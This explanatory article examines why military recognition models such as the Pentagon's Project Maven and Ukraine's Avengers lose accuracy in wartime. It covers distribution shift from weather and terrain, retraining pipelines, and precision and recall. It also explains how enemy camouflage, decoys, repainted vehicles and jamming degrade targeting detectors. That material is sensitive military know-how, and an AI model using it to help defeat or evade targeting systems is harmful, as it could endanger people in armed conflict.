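# How military AI models lose accuracy in wartime as the enemy adapts

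## How recognition models work and why they lose accuracy in war

A recognition model is a machine-learning model that finds and labels objects in images, video or sound. Armies use these models to spot vehicles in drone footage, help drones follow targets, and distinguish the sound of an incoming missile from that of a passing car. The models learn from examples recorded earlier, but war keeps changing what cameras and microphones pick up, and the enemy makes some of these changes to try to defeat the models. A model trained on last month's recordings can therefore become less accurate.

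A good part of the answer has nothing to do with war. It follows from how the models learn and what they put out.

### From labelled images to detections

A recognition model is trained on labelled frames of drone video. Annotators draw a rectangle around each vehicle in a frame and record what it is. The work is slow, and Ukraine's defence ministry lacked the staff for it, so it brought in volunteers and private companies, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and arms makers.

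A neural network is essentially a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a frame and produces boxes and labels. Software measures how far these are from the annotators' boxes, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next frames. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO ran a vehicle detector through its training images 20 times. They flipped images and varied the brightness so that the network would depend less on such details.

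Because this procedure includes no definition of a truck, the model gives weight to any pattern that separates the boxes marked "truck" from the rest of the frame, including the outline, the shadow, the green paint and the road that trucks tend to stand on. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) measured the effect of background by swapping the backgrounds in everyday photographs and leaving the objects unchanged. The five detectors it tested missed between 90% and 227% more objects than in the original photographs.

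Engineers test the finished model on a validation set, labelled examples that they kept out of training. CSIS reports that the Ukrainian ministry's team includes hard cases in its set, such as a tank in other colours, in a bush or under an anti-drone net. A good score on such a set is useful, but it covers only the disguises the team thought to include.

In use, the model receives a new frame and returns a list of detections. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar surroundings, represents each detection as a box, a class label and a confidence score. The score usually runs from 0 to 1 and looks like a probability. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the detections that score 0.8 are right. Engineers can check this on familiar images, but they have no guarantee that it holds on others.

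The raw list can contain many weak candidates, so an engineer sets a threshold, and only candidates that score above it are marked on the operator's screen. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a truck that scores 0.62 is marked, but the same truck under netting might score 0.41 and go unmarked. On a drone, the software then tracks each remaining box from frame to frame.

Raising the threshold reduces false detections but leaves more real objects unmarked. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon et al., 2025), a joint project of Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, reports this trade-off for cars in computer-generated aerial images at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

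Developers often tune the threshold only once, on validation data that resemble the training data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises two studies of road-scene detectors for carrying their thresholds over to changed conditions, where neither has a guaranteed miss rate. Lowering the threshold in the field would probably recover only some of the losses, because in most of the extra misses that Zlotnikov and colleagues recorded, the detectors had produced no usable candidate at any score. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that this is hard to correct later in the process because the later stages of a detector only sort and refine the candidates that the earlier stages propose.

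### Recall, precision and hit rate

Recall is the share of real targets that a model finds, or TP / (TP + FN). Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, or TP / (TP + FP). Here TP is the number of correct detections, FN the number of missed targets and FP the number of false alarms. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and changing the threshold usually raises one and lowers the other.

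Press reports tend to give a single figure for "accuracy". Strictly, accuracy is the share of all answers, yes and no, that are right. This measure works for a model that sorts whole pictures into classes, but hardly works for a detector, because an empty field has any number of places where the model correctly marks nothing. So the figure usually measures something else, and the reader has to guess what. A model with "60% accuracy" might find 60 of every 100 tanks and never raise a false alarm, or it might find all 100 but be wrong in four alarms out of ten, which is a very different result for a reconnaissance unit.

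Katie Livingstone's 2026 report for Air Force Times gives Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, a score of roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's score drops below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The report doesn't say what these percentages measure. In the same article, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. That sounds like a recall below 50%, though Matviyuk may have been counting something else, such as successful lock-ons.

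A third measure, hit rate, is the share of missions that strike their target, and it depends least on the model. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises it from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The gain comes from software that flies the last stretch without needing a radio link or a skilled pilot. In many of these missions a human still picks the target, so the figures don't measure recognition. The enemy can also lower the hit rate without changing the model's recall, for example by shooting drones down. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, a 2026 interview, an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov put electronic warfare at about 10% of all counter-drone efforts and listed nets, interceptor drones and people with shotguns among the other methods.

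### Distribution shift and its three sources

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model meets in use and the data it was trained on. An input unlike anything in the training data is called out of distribution. Deshmukh and colleagues distinguish several forms of shift, and two matter most here. The images can change while the right answer for each stays the same, as when trucks appear in snow. The mix of objects can also change, as when motorcycles replace armoured vehicles on a stretch of front.

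Laboratory tests give some idea of how much accuracy a model can lose when its images come from a new source. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three models to sort aerial photographs by type of scene. The models were right 97–99% of the time on new pictures from the collection they were trained on, and 84–93% of the time on pictures of the same kinds of scene from two other collections.

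Finding small vehicles is harder, and accuracy falls further. Eker and colleagues measured their detector's mean average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold is lowered, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how well the boxes fit. A perfect detector scores 100. Theirs scored 63.3 on infrared drone images from the collections it had trained on, 50.8 on a new collection with a similar view, and 25.6 on one filmed from much lower down. Unfamiliarity explains only part of the drop from 63.3 to 25.6, because the low-altitude images are also harder in themselves. When the team added real images from that collection to the training data, the score on it rose only to 52.3. The gap between 25.6 and 52.3, about 27 points, is therefore a better estimate of the loss from unfamiliarity. The same calculation for the similar collection gives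 about 17 points.

How much accuracy a model loses also depends on its design. *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detectors for drones and ground robots, found that every configuration lost accuracy on out-of-distribution images, but some families of detector kept far more of their accuracy than others.

In none of these tests did anybody try to fool the model. In war there are three sources of shift, and they behave differently.

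The first cause of lost accuracy is natural change, such as snowfall, new leaves or a front that moves from steppe to forest. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, simulated the view from a drone over a city and varied the weather. A detector trained on clear images had a precision of 75% and a recall of 62% on new clear images. In the hardest of three mixed-weather tests, its precision was 16% and its recall 14%. Detectors trained on a single kind of bad weather did better on the same test, with a precision of 40–46% and a recall of about 25%. Even the one trained on blowing maple leaves did better, which suggests that some variety in the training data helps against conditions it does not closely match.

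The fall in precision contrasts with the results of Zlotnikov and colleagues, who found that false alarms held steady or fell when they changed backgrounds. This may be because they left the objects unchanged, while fog and dust obscure the objects too. Real landscapes also cause false alarms. Heorhii Volkov, a Ukrainian drone commander, says in CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* that trees confuse the algorithms, which sometimes misidentify glinting puddles as vehicles.

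Other changes are side effects of fighting. Roads fill with wrecks that resemble working vehicles. Crews weld on improvised armour, which changes a vehicle's outline. Armies also adopt new kinds of vehicle. Volkov told CEPA that motorcycles and quad bikes are now the norm in that sector and are harder to detect. Soldiers presumably ride them because they are fast and small, not because a neural network may have seen too few of them in training.

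The remaining source of accuracy loss is deliberate enemy action. CSIS reports that both armies in Ukraine set out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, and that Russian gun crews hide their weapons under netting, branches and logs. In 2026, trucks with zebra-like stripes appeared on Russian supply roads.

Enemy adaptation is the only one of these sources of shift that depends on how well the model works. Snow falls regardless of the model's accuracy, but an enemy who loses trucks to a good model has a reason to repaint them, and the reason grows stronger with each loss. The model's success therefore helps cause the shift that ends that success. Footage from one winter prepares a model for the next, but an enemy looks for whatever the training data lack, drops the disguises that fail and spreads the ones that work. Errors that would be scattered and occasional under natural shift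 become concentrated on the vehicles the enemy most wants to protect.

The last two sources are hard to separate. A crew welds on a cage to stop a drone's warhead, whether a person or software is steering the drone, so the cage is a response to the success of drones in general. Netting works against human eyes as well as software. Both are countermeasures, meaning changes by the enemy that make a weapon or a model work less well, but neither is proof that the enemy had the model in mind.

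### A worked example: the repainted trucks

Suppose 100 trucks use a road in a week, and a model finds 80 of them and raises 20 false alarms. Its recall is 80%, because it found 80 of the 100 trucks. Its precision is also 80%, because 80 of its 100 detections were trucks.

The enemy now repaints half of the 100 trucks. The model still finds 80% of the 50 trucks in the old paint, or 40, but only 30% of the 50 repainted ones, or 15. It finds 55 trucks in all, so recall is 55%. The same bushes and puddles still cause 20 false alarms, but because the model finds fewer trucks, precision falls to 55 out of 75, or 73%.

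Add a drone crew that checks every alarm, ignores the false ones and hits 70% of the trucks it attacks.

| | Old paint | Half repainted |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks on the road | 100 | 100 |
| Trucks found | 80 | 55 |
| False alarms | 20 | 20 |
| Recall | 80% | 55% |
| Precision | 80% | 73% |
| Trucks hit | 56 | 38 or 39 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 70% |

The hit rate stays the same even though the number of trucks destroyed has fallen by almost a third, so a commander who watches only the hit rate sees nothing wrong. Testing the model on the old validation set doesn't reveal the problem either, because the trucks in it have the old paint and recall on them is still 80%. The number of alarms does fall, from 100 to 75, but a week with less traffic would look much the same. The screen doesn't flag missed trucks, so somebody has to go through the footage by hand, or run software that compares new images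 with old ones, to learn that they were there.

The enemy doesn't need to know anything about neural networks, thresholds or training data to notice that trucks in new paint are burnt less often. It can count the burnt trucks, which are 28 of the 50 in old paint (56%) and 10 or 11 of the 50 in new paint (about 21%). It will then repaint the rest. Recall falls to 30% and precision to 60% until somebody labels enough pictures of the new paint and retrains the model.

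### How electronic warfare reaches a model

Electronic warfare means jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio, radar and satellite-navigation signals. A jammer drowns out a drone's signals by broadcasting strong energy on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Russian units place portable jammers with a radius of roughly 200–300 metres around valuable equipment and use larger ones to cover wide areas. Electronic warfare affects the recognition model indirectly, without changing what a truck looks like.

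Radio interference can damage the video a model receives if the model doesn't run on the drone itself. Ukraine's defence ministry applies some of its models to footage that drones stream back from the front, and interference can cause static, frozen frames or gaps in that footage. If the model was trained on clean footage, this is also distribution shift. A model on a chip aboard the drone gets its video directly from the camera, so radio interference doesn't damage the picture. This is one reason developers have moved recognition on board.

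Jamming also cuts the link to the operator. An onboard model may still find trucks with the same recall and precision, but nobody can confirm them. Volkov's crews double-check automatic target locks because of the trees and puddles. Without that check, false alarms that a person would have rejected can become attacks, so the system of model and operator performs worse.

The slowest route is through retraining. Footage of a new paint scheme has to get from the front to the people who label it, and the updated model has to get back to the devices. Volkov told CEPA that in early 2022 crews recorded video on memory cards and sometimes carried them by hand to a computer; Starlink satellite terminals now stream it live. If the enemy blocks the stream, a unit may have to go back to memory cards. Radio links also need constant attention. The Azov officer told The War Zone that frequencies working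 today may be jammed within a month. These problems prolong the period of low accuracy after the enemy changes something, but they do not affect the model's present accuracy.

### Decay, and models that never worked well

Decay is a fall in a fielded model's accuracy caused by changes in conditions or in the enemy. Many of the failures that people cite as evidence of a clever enemy are not decay, because the model was never more accurate to begin with.

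*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, describes an experimental US Air Force model trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The model was right about 25% of the time, with a confidence of 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The test is a good demonstration of distribution shift, and of how little a confidence score means when new data differ from the training data. It doesn't show a model losing accuracy over time or as an enemy adapts, because this model had never worked from the new angle.

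The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. It also reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that machine vision on small drones was still "raw", and that the cameras on FPV drones, which a pilot flies by watching the video feed, could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Weak guidance software and cheap cameras would explain these failures even without countermeasures.

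Showing that a model has lost accuracy requires results for the same model, on the same measure and against comparable targets, at two dates. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat, while the manufacturer gives 500 metres. These figures may not describe the same camera or software, so the difference is not evidence that a model has lost half its range. Matviyuk's "less than half" is a single reading, so it cannot show whether the model used to find nearly everything or never found more.

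## Project Maven's move from desert video to Ukrainian snow

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using recognition models to find vehicles, people and buildings in drone video and satellite images. Its engineers trained the first models on video from the Middle East. The models lost more than half their accuracy over Philippine jungle and did as badly over Ukrainian snow. Engineers recovered some of the lost accuracy by retraining the models on new images.

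### What the Pentagon set out to build

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven in April 2017. His founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), gave the team the narrow first task of supplying models to support the campaign against Islamic State. The models would detect and classify objects in video from small and medium-altitude drones and alert analysts to them. The team had to organise the labelling, find the computing power and fit the models into existing military systems in 90-day sprints.

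Analysts needed the help because they sometimes got through as little as 4% of the video that drones collected, Katrina Manson says in The Verge's interview *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about how the models performed comes from the 2026 book *Project Maven* by Manson, a Bloomberg reporter.

Training data was hard to get. The military had kept years of drone video in cupboards, Manson told The Wire China, but the team couldn't make it work with current systems and had to get permission from one group after another to collect more. Volunteers from the armed services labelled the images inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on them. The team then tried a series of labelling companies, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which later took over much of the project, now has a $700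 million contract for labelling alone.

### The first field trial

In December 2017 the team tried its models on live video from a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. After a few days, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The team refined the model six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80%.

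Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said local differences made these updates necessary. The team had trained the models on thousands of hours of archived video from the region, but a new site might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that did not appear in the training video. Analysts corrected the software's labelling mistakes, which helped it learn.

This is early but weak evidence that retraining on local data works quickly. The figures came from the project itself, and the drones filmed different scenes over the week, so part of the gain may have come from easier video. A better test would have been to run the first and last versions of the model on the same recordings, but Shanahan described no such comparison.

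Manson's account of the early deployments is much less favorable. She places the first one in Somalia, which may or may not be the trial Shanahan described. She tells Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the models assessed each frame of video separately, so the boxes on the screen flickered on and off. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. A Maven contractor then worked alongside them to tune it, and on one live raid a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human had missed. Even so, more than half of the detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

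A model can score 80% even when most of its detections are wrong. Suppose a video shows 100 real objects. The model labels 80 of them correctly, mislabels the other 20 and draws another 100 boxes around bushes and clouds. It has identified 80% of the objects correctly, but 120 of its 200 detections are wrong. In Somalia, early models labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book.

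*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that experiments with the early models in Somalia reduced civilian harm, though such harm depends on far more than a model's detections.

### From Afghan dust to Philippine jungle

During 2018 the military extended Maven to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. At first the models there mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. They later improved, reaching success rates of 70%, according to the review in The Economist. An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second.

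In the Philippines the models succeeded only 30% of the time. The background there was dense jungle, while in Afghanistan it had mostly been dry, yellowish earth. Manson told The Wire China that the objects differed as well, and put the accuracy at "30 percent or lower".

Such a drop is unsurprising given how the models learn. On pale, bare ground, a dark upright shape with a sharp shadow is usually a person, and a model that relies on that pattern will do well. Under trees, the shadow disappears and the trunks are also dark upright shapes.

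It's harder to say how much of the 40-point drop came from unfamiliarity. Leaves hide people from any camera, so a model trained in the Philippines from the start would probably also have scored below 70%. In the Dutch test of infrared vehicle detectors, adding real images from the new setting recovered about 27 of the 38 points lost. The same calculation isn't possible for the Philippines because Manson and her reviewers give no score after retraining. They don't say whether "success" means recall, precision or something else.

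The half-dozen reviews and interviews that give these figures all rely on Manson. Her numbers are hard to check because the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and its budget is classified. Kraus praises her neutrality but allows that insiders may sometimes have given her a curated view. That is a small concern for the reported failures, since insiders trying to promote the system would have little reason to admit that its accuracy dropped to 30%.

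### Snow, tanks and missing turrets

In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, began testing Maven Smart System for targeting. The software, built mainly by the data company Palantir, shows the models' detections and other intelligence on one map. Maven also began training models on satellite images, since an enemy can shoot down or jam a drone more easily than a satellite. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps was using the system from Wiesbaden, Germany, to look for Russian positions.

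The models almost immediately failed to recognise tanks, especially in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, according to Manson's account in The Wire China. The ground was now white, and the targets were the armoured vehicles of a large conventional army. The viewpoint had probably changed too, because the early models were trained on drone video and the corps now depended heavily on satellites. The published accounts mostly attribute the failure to the snow and the unfamiliar tanks, but no one seems to have measured the causes separately.

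The models in Ukraine also couldn't tell working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. A model that has learned to recognise a tank from above by its hull, turret and long gun may miss a hull without a turret, or label the wreck as a working tank. The corps therefore couldn't use the models for battle damage assessment, which means checking whether a strike has destroyed its target. An army that can't recognise a wreck may fire scarce shells at it again.

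The team could not have had a suitable model ready for everything, because training a single one might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021–22 the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. At 10,000 images each, building even those from scratch would take some 240,000 images. Adapting a model that already works elsewhere usually takes far fewer, so the team retrained the models it had.

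### Retraining on the road to Kyiv

The Americans first directed satellites to collect more images. They sent these to the United States, where the companies that supplied the models, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, used them to retrain the models. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the targeting cell pressed the companies for better versions overnight.

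Much of the new training data came from the long line of Russian armour trying to reach Kyiv. This material was convenient because a few images could supply many examples, and annotators could be fairly sure that a vehicle in the line was Russian. A commercial satellite photograph from 27 February shows hundreds of military vehicles near Ivankiv, north-west of the capital.

A model trained mostly on pictures of tanks in a row on a road may depend on the row and the road to recognize them, and be worse at detecting a single tank at the edge of a wood. Manson doesn't report that this happened. But detectors in laboratory tests miss many more objects when researchers change only the background, so engineers would have needed pictures of scattered and hidden vehicles as well.

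We can infer little about the whole retraining lag from the speed of a single round of retraining. "Overnight" describes how fast the companies worked on a new version, but Manson also told The Wire China that the scores "started to come back up" and that this took time. Kraus writes that by May, about ten weeks after the invasion, the corps was frequently passing finds to the Ukrainians, after resolving some early technical difficulties.

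The corps called these finds "points of interest" to avoid the legal weight of the word "target". Each typically included a slightly imprecise location, an elevation and a time. On some days the corps passed along 70 with Maven's help, and on its record day in 2022 it passed along 267.

The figure of 267 shows that the system had become useful, but it doesn't measure the models' accuracy, because output also rises with more satellite images, staff and demand. Demand certainly rose once the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, a launcher for satellite-guided rockets that made it easier to hit what Maven found.

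People also had to filter out many mistakes. Long after the deployment in Ukraine began, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to the review in The Economist. At that rate, 100 square kilometres of countryside would yield 1,000 false alarms. If that area held 50 tanks and the model found 30, recall would be 60% but precision only about 3%. The reported rate may have come from unusually cluttered ground, but even a tenth of it would produce two false alarms for each real tank in this example.

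### The 2024 scores and the Iran war

The scores Air Force Times gave in 2026, 84% for people and roughly 60% for Maven, almost certainly come from an older test, since Bloomberg published the same two figures in 2024. York (2024) summarised them for the Kyiv Independent in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. They measure how often soldiers and the software correctly identified a tank in several types of image, and Maven's score fell to 30% in snow. The soldiers probably belonged to the 18th Airborne Corps, which had shown Manson the system in 2023 for a Bloomberg magazine article.

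The scores don't establish that retraining raised Maven's accuracy from 10–30% in early 2022 to 60% two years later. The 60% may reflect easier conditions, since the score in snow was 30%, no better than the top of the 2022 range. Either snow stays difficult even for a model trained on it, because it covers vehicles and hides their edges, or the test used models that hadn't been trained on enough of it.

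The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has produced many figures about Maven, but no public accuracy score. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before it existed. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an official at the geospatial agency tells Manson that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, raised it to 5,000.

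These are measures of speed. The count of targets struck could still be 13,000 if the models missed half of Iran's missile launchers. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed, but that does not show how many targets the systems missed or mislabelled.

The most notorious error of the war seems to have had another cause. On the first day, US forces struck a girls' school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base, and the historian Kevin Baker, quoted in The Verge, blamed people who had failed to update a database. Retraining a recognition model wouldn't have corrected that out-of-date information.

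Iran is an easier test than Ukraine of whether Maven works in new terrain, because much of it is dry, open country like the places where Maven started. But according to Airwars, Maven's accuracy can drop even in deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change how the land looks.

The programme has tried to apply the lesson of 2022 to a possible war over Taiwan by collecting training data in advance. Since 2023 it has gathered a huge number of images of Chinese vessels, and in 2025 officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model recognising a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be". Even a model trained on many pictures of the right ships can still fail in unfamiliar conditions. Some of the drone boats meant to carry the models have only one camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can make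 a model lose track of a ship.

### How much of the loss came from the enemy

In the known cases, enemy adaptation caused very little of the models' loss of accuracy. Some of the loss came from the environment, such as jungle in the Philippines and snow in Ukraine. The models also struggled to recognise Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, mostly to Ukrainian fire. The Russian army lined up its armour in plain view on the way to Kyiv, which provided images for repairing the models.

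Most of this isn't decay either, because the models already couldn't find tanks in snow before the winter of 2022. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, describes a case closer to decay. Soldiers noticed that a model they had been using was becoming less accurate, again because of the weather. It still worked, but they took the problem to the developers, who quickly improved it for a range of weather. The study gives no accuracy scores.

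Airwars lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things that hinder Maven in Ukraine. Of these, only decoys are a deliberate enemy tactic. Russian crews also hide their guns under nets and branches, so enemy action may well explain some of what Maven has missed since 2022. Nobody outside the programme can say how much without accuracy scores for scenes with and without decoys or netting.

In April 2024 a New York Times article drawn from David Sanger's book *New Cold Wars* reported mixed results for Maven in Ukraine. An extract from the book, published in the Australian Financial Review as *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine's war machine* (2024), describes Russia as adapting much faster than expected to the technology that had given Ukraine its early advantage. Russia barely used electronic warfare in the first year of the war, but by 2024 was using it fully. It confused waves of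 drones that the United States had helped to provide and sometimes sent HIMARS rockets off course by interfering with their guidance.

All of this affects navigation and radio links, so it lowers the hit rate without changing the recall of a model in Germany that searches satellite images. The record of 267 points of interest dates from 2022, when Russia was hardly jamming. By 2024 the same list of coordinates would have led to fewer destroyed targets, even if every coordinate had been correct.

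## Ukraine's Avengers pipeline from drone footage to retrained models

Ukraine's nearest equivalent to Maven is Avengers, a family of recognition models that search drone video for Russian vehicles, guns and soldiers. A team in the defence ministry builds them. The team's first models became much less useful within months, and most of what it has built since is meant to make models easier to replace.

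### Roadside cameras and the retreat from the north

In early 2022, Russian columns were driving across northern Ukraine, and the army urgently needed to know which vehicles were where. According to CSIS, volunteers collected video from fixed cameras along the main roads, labelled it and trained models to recognise the equipment. They took the locations from the video's metadata. The volunteers later became the Avengers team.

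After the Russians withdrew from the north, few of their vehicles passed Ukrainian roadside cameras, so the footage and the models trained on it were not much help. CSIS gives no accuracy scores from this period, and the models may still have recognised a Russian truck on a road as well as ever, in which case their accuracy had not decayed. Russia retreated because its attack on Kyiv had failed, not as a countermeasure.

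The team couldn't simply run the old models on drone video. A roadside camera films passing vehicles from the same angle, at about the same distance and against the same background, while a drone films them from above, at any height and from any direction. If a frame 1,920 pixels wide covers 500 metres of ground, a 7-metre truck is about 27 pixels long, and the wheels and cab that were obvious from the roadside blur together.

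The team also had far more drone footage than it had handled before. It responded by working less on individual models and more on a shared dataset, a secure place to test outsiders' software, and links to the army's other systems. This was sensible, because a well-organised dataset can still supply training examples when a model has to be replaced.

### Collecting video through Delta and VEZHA

Delta is the Ukrainian army's shared digital map of the battlefield, which commanders and many soldiers open on a phone or tablet. It takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day. Its VEZHA component handles live drone video. Several operators can watch the same stream and log what they see, such as a tank's position or an artillery strike, and each entry goes onto the map with a screenshot.

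The logs are probably also useful for training, because an annotator with a note that a tank appeared at 14:32 can go straight to the right few seconds of a two-hour flight.

The recognition models rank the same streams by how much is happening in them, so that operators watch an assault before an empty field. VEZHA's staff also run a slower analysis after the flight, but to save computing power the ministry limits it to the hardest footage, filmed from high up or at low resolution. People can usually read video from a low-flying Mavic, a Chinese consumer drone, unaided. In late 2024 people still did most of the classifying and logging.

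A separate archive belongs to OCHI, a non-profit system that originally let commanders see video from all nearby drone crews on one screen. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters that it had gathered over 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 drones since 2022 and was adding six terabytes a day. Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI* repeats these figures, which are some years old, so the archive is presumably larger now.

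Dmitriev calls the video "food for the AI". At 30 frames a second, 2 million hours comes to about 216 billion frames. Developers can use raw video to teach a network general visual patterns, but to teach it what a Russian howitzer looks like, they need frames in which somebody has marked the howitzers.

### Labels and the validation set

Maven's volunteers had labelled images inconsistently. Avengers also relied on a mix of volunteers and companies, and addressed this problem by giving them labelling standards. The standards cover the object itself and metadata such as the image's resolution and the season.

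The extra fields help engineers diagnose a model's errors. If a model starts missing trucks in November, they can compare its recall on snowy and bare ground, or on sharp and blurred frames, to find out which kind of picture it needs more of without looking through the images again. The fields also let the team filter what it calls the "universal military data set" into smaller sets, such as winter footage from one type of drone.

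The team built the validation set, which includes repainted and hidden vehicles, separately from the training data, and CSIS reports that their content doesn't overlap. Overlap is harder to avoid with video than with photographs because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If one goes into training and the other into validation, a model can score well just by memorising the scene. Keeping all the frames from a flight in the same set avoids most of this problem.

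A validation set also becomes outdated, as the repainted trucks showed. But if the team replaces the old examples, it can no longer compare the new model's score with the old one's. Teams usually keep part of the set unchanged for comparison and report the score on recent examples separately. The Ukrainian ministry doesn't publish either score.

### Small models

Avengers and the outside teams build many small models instead of a single large one. Each handles one kind of data, such as satellite images or footage from a particular drone. CSIS reports that, in the team's experience, small models can be much more accurate on drone footage than a comprehensive one. CSIS gives no scores for this comparison, and the difference may be partly due to the limited computing power available for a large model.

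A smaller model trained on fewer examples can be retrained much faster. The computation needed to train a network is roughly proportional to the number of adjustable values in it, multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. A model with a tenth as many adjustable values, trained on a twentieth as many frames for the same number of passes, needs about one two-hundredth of the computation. If the large model takes a week to train, the smaller one takes about 50 minutes on the same computers. People still have to film and label the new examples, which takes as long as before.

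Small models also run on the cheap chips that fit in an expendable drone. Engineers can test an update to a small model against one narrow use, and a faulty update doesn't stop the models for other cameras from working.

Footage from one type of drone covers fewer heights, landscapes and kinds of blur, so a model trained only on that footage gets more out-of-distribution images in the field. It is also less accurate on rare targets, because it has fewer pictures of them to train on. If the shared dataset holds 2,000 pictures of a certain radar vehicle, spread evenly over 20 types of drone, the model for each type gets only 100. Developers can reduce the problem by first training a model on the whole dataset and then adapting a copy to each camera.

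Upkeep is probably the most serious burden in a war where the enemy keeps changing its equipment. If Russia changes the paint scheme on its trucks, a team with 20 models that detect trucks has to retrain, test and deliver all 20.

### Testing and delivery

A validation score is calculated from recorded images, so it doesn't measure whether a drone stays on course when its camera shakes. Manufacturers can test that with military experts at the Iron Range, a testing ground for new products. It ran more than 550 tests in its first year, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* (2026). The tests cover all sorts of military equipment, not just recognition models.

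When a model runs on Delta's servers, engineers can replace it once and every operator who opens a stream gets the new version. Updating a model that runs on drones means loading it onto the chip in each one, including those already in boxes near the front. A factory can put the new version in the next batch, but crews may fly the old stock first, so for a while Delta's models may recognise a repainted truck that the software on an attack drone doesn't.

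Many more chips will soon need updating. Ukraine's government wants to equip every frontline drone with computer vision as quickly as possible, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

### How outside developers use the data

Companies rather than the ministry make most of the models that run on drones, and they need combat footage to train them. Some use material from their customers' missions or from social media. Since 2026 the ministry has also offered them two protected platforms, each with different data.

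The Brave1 Dataroom opened in January 2026. Brave1 is the government's defence-technology cluster, and the software comes from Palantir, the company behind much of Maven Smart System. The Dataroom holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* says the aim is to help interceptor drones find and destroy such targets by themselves.

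The need comes from the number of drones Russia builds. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's top commander, put Russian production at more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day, with plans for 1,000. At that rate, it would be hard to find a skilled pilot for every interceptor. Because the data is sensitive, the Dataroom admitted only Ukrainian companies at its launch, and they have to pass a security check. More than 100 have since gained access. The images vary in weather, time of day and type of sensor, which should make the models less dependent on clear skies.

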